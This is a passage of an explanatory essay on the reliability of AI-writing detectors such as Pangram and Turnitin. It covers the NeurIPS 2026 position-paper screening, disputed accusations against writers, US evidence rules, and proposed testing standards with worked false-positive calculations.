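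This goes too far as a general claim about detectors. If a detector flags AI-written essays at 99 times the rate of human-written ones, and AI wrote 10% of the essays, a flagged essay is 92% likely to be AI-written. But a university can claim that figure only if it knows the detector's error rates on writing like its students', and Turnitin's warning is a reason to doubt that a customer could defend it.

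### How NeurIPS screened its position papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. For 2026, the chairs required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They feared that reviewers would otherwise spend their time checking polished text that the people submitting it had never checked.

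According to their published account (NeurIPS, 2026), the chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram 3.3.2, which splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags any window that scores above 0.75. A paper's overall score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. Of 969 papers, 273 scored 100%.

The chairs found this surprisingly high and checked it in several ways. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The papers were all from 2022 and written before ChatGPT was released. Pangram flagged fewer than half the windows in every paper. By PCAST's rule, the upper limit on the share of such papers that would wrongly score 50% or more is about 1.9%. However, the papers had been public for four years, so Pangram may have trained on them.

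A few AI-generated sentences might also be enough to get a long window of text flagged, so the chairs repeated the screening with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter windows also made the test less likely to flag text that really was AI-generated. Of ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT, seven still scored 90% or more.

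Finally, they took one passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter or replace it in 12 ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. But they tested each permitted use only ten times, and ten tests without an error can't rule out an error rate as high as 26%. Pangram also seems most likely to make mistakes on permitted editing. In the study of polished research abstracts, it flagged 64%, although the prompt asked for more than grammar corrections.

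The chairs then rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the track, and gave the authors of another 123 a chance to defend themselves.

| Pangram score | Further grounds | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
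| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance |

The further grounds are weaker than they look. Authors who had used no AI had to say so to be truthful, and saying so made them subject to the lowest threshold in the table. The chairs could reply that a false declaration itself breaks the rules, but they would be relying on the detector to show that it was false. A second rejected paper by the same author also adds little if Pangram misreads that author's style.

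The results are strong evidence about the track as a whole. The share of position papers scoring 100% rose from 8.2% the previous year to 28.2% in 2026, and false positives alone can hardly explain such a large increase. The results are much weaker evidence that each of the 178 papers broke the rule, which allowed some AI editing.

One researcher whose paper the chairs rejected complained that the detector was uncalibrated. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran Pangram on the track chairs' own papers and got scores of 24% to 69%, but said this didn't necessarily mean AI had written them. Those scores may be false positives or reflect AI editing, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. In the chairs' screening, a paper that scored 69% would have been rejected unless its authors had declared some AI use.

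### Writers who say they were falsely accused

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word. She told the client so but didn't press the matter because the job was minor. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI* (2026) reports that she has since changed her writing style.

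A British literary agent dropped a first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a UK publisher checked it with Pangram and found signs of AI. Publishers in several countries had already agreed deals for the book. Before offering it to them, the agent had run parts of it through the Grammarly and Winston AI detectors, and both classified the text as human-written. In a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reprinted on Substack from another newsletter, the agent said the agency could no longer represent the author and would unwind the deals. The author admits using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting. She denies using AI to write the book and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

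Pangram has done better than many rivals in tests, so its result could deserve more weight than the other two. But the letter doesn't say how much of the novel Pangram flagged, which matters a great deal for a long text. A novel of 90,000 words contains about 300 windows of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flagged one human window in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in the book would be about one in four. Flags on most of the windows would be far stronger evidence than a single flag.

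In another dispute, researchers using Pangram publicly labelled three Wall Street Journal opinion pieces as partly or wholly AI-generated, but an editor at the paper got different results when he ran the articles through Pangram's website. The researchers' database listed two as "mixed", while his scan rated one of those entirely human and the other entirely AI. The database listed the third as AI, and his scan rated it 44% AI. According to Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, the editor concluded that such results discredit any accusation based on Pangram. One of the writers said he doesn't use AI at all, and another said he uses ChatGPT to check grammar but doesn't paste in its output.

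The editor's conclusion is too sweeping. The same version of a detector gives the same text the same score, and the researchers may have used an older version or differently formatted text. His test does show that an accusation should include the detector version and the exact text checked, because otherwise the accused can't reproduce the result.

Many readers also mistake Pangram's "100% AI" for 100% confidence, according to deBoer's *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. Turnitin's percentage, like Pangram's, is the share of the text flagged as AI, so the 100% in Newby's case didn't mean that the detector was certain. This misreading resembles the overstatement in hair testimony, except that readers can draw the exaggerated conclusion from the number themselves, without an examiner stating it.

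Some writers object to any public score. After Substack introduced a detection tool, one critic quoted in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* said that using detectors starts from suspicion and leaves no room for dialogue between writers and readers. Substack replied that its tools give readers more context and don't affect how easily people find a newsletter on the platform.

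### How knowing the score affects later judgements

When the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint after the Madrid bombings, the second examiner knew the first one's answer before confirming it. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues used that mistake in an experiment. They gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints they had themselves declared matches years earlier, but told them the prints were from the Madrid error. One examiner still declared a match, three ruled it out, and one couldn't decide. Since the prints hadn't changed, the false story probably changed the other four examiners' minds.

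A detector score can influence a teacher in the same way. Suppose a teacher sees a score of 100%, then compares the essay with the student's earlier work and finds the style suspiciously smooth. The teacher might not have noticed the smoothness without the score, so it may not be independent evidence. The Washington State instructors who used a high score as a prompt to compare essays ran this risk. A colleague who hadn't seen the score could make the comparison more fairly.

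Vanderbilt University advises teachers to compare an essay's style with the student's other writing and to check its facts and sources. This bias is more likely to affect the teacher's impression of the style than a check of whether a cited book exists. The score may still affect whose bibliography the teacher checks, and an invented reference doesn't prove that a chatbot was used, because people occasionally invent references themselves.

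The agent for *Wild Horse Country* saw eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She had no doubts about the book until a publisher told her of Pangram's result. After that, the drafts were no longer enough to convince her. She may have been right to change her mind, since someone could ask a chatbot for a series of drafts, but in her letter she doesn't point to anything in the drafts that looked wrong.

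At NeurIPS, fixed thresholds left little room for this bias in the automatic rejections, because nobody had to judge the prose. They also made the decisions depend mostly on the score. But the people who reviewed the 123 appeals knew that every paper they saw had scored between 80% and 90%.

### Who has to prove what

In an American criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can cross-examine the prosecution's experts. Juries still convicted people on flawed hair evidence, but the defendants at least had a formal right to challenge it.

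Adelphi's rules required a finding to rest on a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning more likely than not. In practice, as the professor told Newby, the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim". Washington State placed the burden more firmly on the accuser by refusing to accept a score alone. But students couldn't see Turnitin's score, so they had no chance to raise a problem before the instructor saw it.

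The NeurIPS chairs openly put the burden of proof on authors. To keep a paper in the running, the 123 had to share an online version history, identify the draft from before they used AI, and show that AI had added no new substance. The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't have to tell responsible AI users from irresponsible ones. This is more defensible at a conference than in a criminal court, because an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. But the policy had asked authors only to declare their AI use, not to record every stage, and an honest author who wrote offline and saved over old drafts would have had nothing to show. There was no ordinary right of appeal for the 178 rejected papers.

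In publishing, the agency's contract forbade AI use beyond background research, but the agent's letter describes no hearing and no agreed standard of proof.

Anyone can paste an essay into Pangram's website and see a score, but few students or novelists could measure how often the detector flags human essays of that kind. They would need hundreds of essays of known origin and access to the version of the detector used to accuse them.

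### Rule 702 and the Daubert test

On paper, American courts have asked for more than this since 1993. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested they ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. Judges can weigh these factors differently from case to case.

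Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony must now show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Reliable methods correspond to what PCAST calls foundational validity, and reliable application to what it calls validity as applied.

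A detector such as Pangram could do well on some of these points. Independent researchers have tested it and published error rates, evidence that hair examiners could not offer for decades. Opposing lawyers would ask whether those tests used the same version of the detector and the same kind of writing as in the case. An expert who relied on Turnitin would also have to explain the company's warning about accuracy.

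Rule 702 keeps out unreliable evidence only when judges enforce it, and they went on admitting bite-mark evidence long after Daubert. It also doesn't bind universities or publishers, so the judge in Newby's case could annul the finding without applying the rule to Turnitin's detector or asking how often the detector is wrong. The question a detector would raise in court is much closer to the one in the New York murder trial where the judge excluded DNA software because no one had tested it enough.

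### Draft rules for AI evidence

Rule 702 may not cover a witness who isn't an expert. Suppose an office clerk pastes a disputed letter into a detector, prints the result and brings it to court. The clerk can confirm that the printout is genuine but can't say how often the program is wrong.

In August 2025, the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts federal evidence rules sought public comment on a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would require AI output to meet Rule 702's conditions even when no expert witness presents it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) reports that some commentators saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also disagreed over whether a court should ever admit such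 evidence without an expert to explain it.

The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. A party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. The accompanying note lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
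- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works

According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually find that the party offering the result hasn't shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and citing validation studies with low error rates. This approach is close to PCAST's position on black-box studies and would suit a trained classifier.

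Draft Rule 901(c) deals with the opposite problem, in which one party offers a recording or document as genuine and the other calls it a deepfake. At present, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it authentic. Under the draft, the challenger would first have to go beyond a bare claim and present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the item with generative AI. Only then would the party offering it have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

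A challenger might cite a detector's flag first. The draft doesn't specify whether a flag would be enough, and judges deciding such preliminary questions are generally not bound by the ordinary evidence rules. A detector's score could therefore influence a ruling on authenticity without the party relying on it having to satisfy Rule 702 or Rule 707. Some detectors flag a large share of genuine images and video, so a low standard at this stage could put many real recordings in doubt.

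On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised Rule 707 for another round of comment, preferring to consult technology experts first. It also kept Rule 901(c) in reserve, because courts had seen few disputes over deepfakes. In a survey of federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, only 15 said they had dealt with the issue. That is some evidence that such disputes are rare, but judges couldn't report fakes that nobody noticed.

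The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary and how to make it workable. Beforehand, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that lobbies on court rules, asked it to consider whether a party can properly challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee had already acknowledged this concern in its note and suggested that judges warn juries not to assume a machine's output is reliable.

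Neither draft has become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that worries about the burden on lawyers, the pace of the technology and the difficulty of defining AI have held up the project, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. If they shelve it, federal judges can still use Rule 702 to question an expert who relies on a detector, but they will have no specific rule for cases where a clerk presents a detector's printout without an expert.

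## What to require before relying on a detector

With no rule written for detectors, each university, publisher or court has to decide for itself what evidence to ask for. PCAST's criteria and the detectors' record so far suggest seven requirements:

1. Outsiders test the detector blind, on the institution's own kind of material.
2. The results name the detector's version and list the generators tested, with dates.
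3. Someone repeats the test when a major new model comes out, and keeps older models in it.
4. The false positive rate comes with confidence limits for each group of writers.
5. A fixed rule settles how to count "mixed" and unclear verdicts.
6. Reports state the error rates and claim no more than the tests support.
7. An accused person gets the score, the version and the test record.

### Blind tests on the institution's own material

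Workado's customers relied on test results from the wrong kind of writing. A university can avoid this by testing a detector on its own students' work. It collects essays known to be written by people, has current chatbots answer the same assignments, and removes any formatting that reveals which essays are which. Someone with no stake in the result then runs the essays through the detector and counts the errors.

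A newsroom would need a detector tested on pictures in the condition in which it receives them. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, proposes judging detectors by how well they cope with different languages, cultures and technical conditions. In 36% of the cases it analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, for reasons such as heavy compression.

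Knowing the answer can sway a fingerprint examiner. A program can't be swayed this way, but its developer can train it on the test texts or tune it to suit them. NIST (2026) guards against this in its challenge for text detectors. Developers submit the whole program as a self-contained package, and NIST runs it on its own servers, normally with no network connection, on texts kept hidden from the developers.

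Testing a detector on hidden texts isn't enough if those texts are too similar to its training data. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a contest in which the two best teams, Pangram and Leidos, scored 99.3%. But every generator and kind of writing in the test also appeared in the training data, so the test resembled a closed-set firearms study. The contest also allowed a false positive rate of 5%, at which a detector would wrongly flag 450 of 9,000 human essays.

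The AI essays should include some that have been altered to evade detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial tool made for this purpose, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

### How many human essays are enough?

Suppose a university wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of its students' essays. If the detector flags none of n independent human essays, the university needs

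(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 essays. If the detector makes one false flag, the number rises to about 4,740, and with two it is about 6,300.

A test that allows no false flags will often fail a good detector. A detector with a true false-flag rate of one in 5,000, a fifth of the highest rate the university can accept, has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 essays without a false flag. If the university uses 6,300 essays and allows two false flags, the same detector passes about 87% of the time. The university has to choose the number of essays beforehand, because adding essays until the result looks good would give a bad detector extra chances to pass.

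A small test can't establish that a detector's false positive rate is very low. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most models when they capped its false positive rate at 0.01%. But they had 1,992 human passages, so meeting the cap meant only that Pangram flagged none of them, and its true false positive rate could have been 15 times the cap.

Ideally, each of the 3,000 essays comes from a different student. If each student supplies m essays, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on essays by the same person, then roughly

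effective number of essays = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a detector is tested on five essays from each of 600 students, and its errors on essays by the same student have a correlation of 0.1. The 3,000 essays then provide about as much information as 2,140 independent ones. If the detector wrongly flags none of them, the test shows only that its false positive rate is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence.

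Running the detector costs less than the staff time needed to find essays and make sure that people wrote them. At the average prices that Jabarian and Imas found in 2025, scoring 3,000 passages would cost about $68 with Pangram, $125 with OriginalityAI and $171 with GPTZero. Long essays would cost a few times more.

### Where to find human writing in 2026

The best source is a university's own archive of work from before ChatGPT, which most developers have never seen. Turnitin may be an exception, since it stores many submitted papers to check later ones for copying.

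Public writing is easier to get but makes a less trustworthy test, because developers may have trained on it. For its test, Epoch AI had a coding agent extract blog posts and stories from web-archive copies saved before 2022, then check each passage against its source and publication date. Old files also need cleaning. Nakajima and Mizuno discarded 2,382 of 37,307 journal records, nearly all because the abstract field held something else, such as standard text about the journal.

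Archives can't show how often a detector falsely flags writing by people who have grown up reading chatbot prose. For that, a university needs recent supervised writing, such as exam answers typed on computers without internet access. Exam prose differs from coursework, and few universities will have 3,000 suitable scripts. But 300 recent texts with no false flags would show that the false-flag rate is below 1%, which is enough to rule out a large increase for current students.

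Sending students' old essays to an outside company also raises privacy problems. If the developer agreed, the university could avoid them by running the detector on its own computers, as NIST does.

### Versions, new models and repeat tests

A published error rate should state which version of the detector was tested, because otherwise no one can tell whether the rate applies to the program now in use. The version is easy to record. Epoch AI's test record, for example, lists Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 and OriginalityAI's Turbo 3.0.2. Developers can update a detector without notice, so a university should also have a contract that requires warning of each update.

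An update to the detector can change how it scores human writing, so the university has to repeat its test on human essays with the new version. A new generator can affect only the detection rate, because an unchanged detector will give the human essays the same scores as before. The detection rate is much easier to check. A sample of 100 essays from the new generator gives a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a detection rate of 95% from the 27% that followed GPT-5's release.

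Nakajima and Mizuno argue that detectors should be retested when new models come out rather than at fixed intervals. Comparing a new model's vocabulary with that of earlier models can help show which releases to test most urgently. A university should save the essays it generates with each model, because companies withdraw old models and students' earlier work may still come under suspicion. Scoring 400 texts from each of 23 models, as Nakajima and Mizuno did, would cost about $210 at Pangram's average price in 2025.

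### Error rates for each group of writers

A detector with a low average error rate can still have a high one for second-language writers or in one department. Mikros recommends reporting error rates by linguistic and demographic group. This is probably the most expensive of the seven requirements, because showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 essays per group, or about 12,000 for four groups.

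Some groups are too small to supply that many essays. If the university has 300 essays by autistic students and the detector flags none, the upper limit for those students is 1%. Universities could lower that limit by pooling their essays. Until they do, a report on an autistic student's essay should give the 1% limit, even if the limit for all students is 0.1%.

### A fixed rule for unclear verdicts

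Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as an error on both human and AI passages, so a detector couldn't improve its results by giving that verdict in place of a definite one. A university can use the same rule for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and test edited drafts separately.

The university has to use the same rule in practice that it tested. If a "mixed" verdict leads to an investigation, it counts as a flag, and mixed verdicts on human-written texts belong in the false positive rate, even if they raise it as sharply as they did for the admissions essays. The university should also record how many texts the detector refused to score. These requirements cost no money, but they may make the detector look less accurate than advertised.

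### What the report and the accused person should get

In *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026), a digital forensics specialist and two lawyers object that deepfake detectors often give a figure such as "86%" without accounting for innocent explanations, such as file compression. Such a figure can mislead even when the detector separates human from AI content perfectly. If a detector scores every human text at 0.6 and every AI text at 0.9, its AUROC is 1, but anyone who reads 0.6 as a 60% chance of AI and acts on scores above 0.5 will accuse every human writer. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) warn of this danger because some detectors they tested gave high scores to human-written summaries.

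A better report, with invented figures, might read:

> Version 4.1 of the detector flagged this essay. In our test in March, it flagged none of 3,000 essays by our students, so it probably flags fewer than one in 1,000 human-written essays. The detector caught 60% of essays by the chatbots then in common use. This result does not give the probability that AI wrote the essay.

The university can ask a few dozen staff what the wording means. If many answer "99.9% certain", the report needs rewriting.

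The accused student needs the same report, along with the exact text that the university checked and the full test record. These should be enough for an outsider to reproduce the score. That may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn that version of the detector. Pangram has withdrawn the version that NeurIPS used, so reproducing a NeurIPS score now would presumably require the company's help. A contract should therefore require the developer to keep each version available until the time for appeals has passed.

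### Stricter requirements for more serious uses

Some uses of a detector don't need all this evidence. The limits in the table are judgements, and an institution could justify different ones.

| Use | Evidence to require | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating AI use across a collection | Both error rates on similar texts, and a recent test on the generators in use | A published estimate with a range, and no action against individuals |
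| Choosing what to look at more closely | A false positive rate below 1% in each group | A second look by someone who hasn't seen the score |
| Punishing someone | All seven requirements, with a false positive rate below 0.1% in the person's group | A hearing, and a penalty only if other evidence supports it |

For an estimate, a few false flags hardly matter, but an outdated detection rate can make AI use look much rarer than it is.

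When a flag leads only to a second look, a false positive rate of 1% means staff reread 90 of every 9,000 human essays. This does little harm if the students never hear of it. The university should mix some unflagged essays into the pile, so that readers can't assume every essay is suspect. Readers may also find AI-generated essays that the detector missed.

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% isn't always low enough to justify punishment. Suppose AI wrote 2% of the essays in a course, and the detector catches only 20% of those because most came from a new model. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 200, and a flagged essay has about an 80% chance of being AI-written. A university that punished every flagged student would wrongly punish about one in five of them. Mikros also advises against relying on a detector alone when the stakes are high.

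### What other evidence a penalty needs

The most useful evidence doesn't depend on the style of the prose. For example, a university can penalise an invented reference without deciding who or what wrote the essay.

A document history that shows a student revising an essay over several days is good evidence of innocence, although software could fake it. Seeing 1,500 words appear at once is weaker evidence of guilt, because people often write in one program and paste into another.

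In an interview, a teacher can ask the student to explain the argument or say why they chose a source. Nerves, disability or a long delay can make an honest student do badly, and a dishonest one can study the essay beforehand. Putting the same questions to a few students whom no one suspects would show how well honest writers usually do.

If students who used AI are five times as likely to fail the interview as those who didn't, and the interviewer doesn't know the score, a failed interview raises the probability that the student in the example used AI from 80% to 95%. That ratio is a guess, and a university that relies on interviews should measure it.

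### Are people better judges than detectors?

Whether unaided human judgement is worse than a detector, as some defenders of detectors argue, depends on the reader. In a 2025 experiment that Jabarian and Imas cite, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to sort 300 articles into human-written and AI-generated. Those who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. But the majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article, fewer errors than most of the detectors made.

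Five experienced readers judging together made one mistake in 300, but their true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and few universities can have five such readers judge every essay. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can recognise AI text but don't think they can check the volume of writing that needs it. A teacher working alone is likely to do worse than the group. Washington State's vice provost cited an error rate of at least 4% for experts, which is far above Pangram's in most tests.

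A well-tested detector is probably fairer than a single teacher's hunch, but a poor detector can be far worse than an experienced reader. Teachers can test themselves on old essays mixed with AI ones, though a teacher who makes no mistakes on 50 human essays could still have a false positive rate of up to about 6%. A university that won't punish students on a detector's score alone should not punish them on a teacher's impression alone either.

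### Cost, secrecy and short-lived results

A small college may not be able to afford the full standard. It could share a test with other colleges whose students write similarly, since the same 3,000 essays would work for all of them. If it can't do that, it can still use a detector to estimate how common AI writing is, or not use one at all.

Publishing test results could also help people evade detection. Students who see that a detector misses 80% of one model's text will know which model to use. The false positive rate doesn't help them evade detection, and it is the figure an innocent student needs most. A university could publish the false positive rates and share the detection rates for particular models in confidence, only with the accused student, their adviser and the hearing board.

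Another objection is that no detector stays validated for long. A university can limit the work by running the small test after each major release and repeating the large one only when the detector changes, or perhaps once a year to allow for changes in students' writing.

### Existing standards and proposals

NIST's challenge comes closest to an independent test of text detectors. NIST runs fixed programs on hidden texts, requires identical inputs to give identical outputs, publishes results under the teams' names and forbids the teams to advertise their standing. But NIST scores detectors by AUROC and by the average squared error of their scores, not by the false positive rate at a set threshold, and its plan doesn't call for separate results by group of writers. The earlier pilot covered only summaries and left out text that people and AI had written together.

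Two governments are testing detectors of fake images and video. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security plans recurring tests with harder material and named results. In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a framework for testing detectors against problems such as fraud and sexual abuse. The government says the results will set standards for industry once the work is complete.

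Ronin4n6 Labs applied the principles that NIST uses to review forensic methods in its *New White Paper* (2026) and concluded that detectors of AI-generated video don't yet meet the standard for forensic use. The lab's *A Forensic Perspective on Detecting AI‑Generated Audio* reports that no published validation study of audio detectors meets the usual forensic criteria. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method it uses outside the method's intended scope. But it sets no error rate for AI detectors, and it doesn't cover university misconduct offices, which aren't testing laboratories.

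Mikros's proposals, which are not binding, overlap most with the seven requirements. Besides error rates by group, he recommends claims tied to particular model versions, benchmarks that keep up with new models, and reports that give a degree of AI involvement with confidence limits.

The FTC's order against Workado is legally binding. It requires the company to keep the evidence for its accuracy claims and to file compliance reports for four years. CyberScoop interprets the order as requiring Workado to repeat its tests and update its software for newer models whenever it makes such a claim. But the order applies only to these claims, so Workado could stop testing if it stopped advertising its accuracy.
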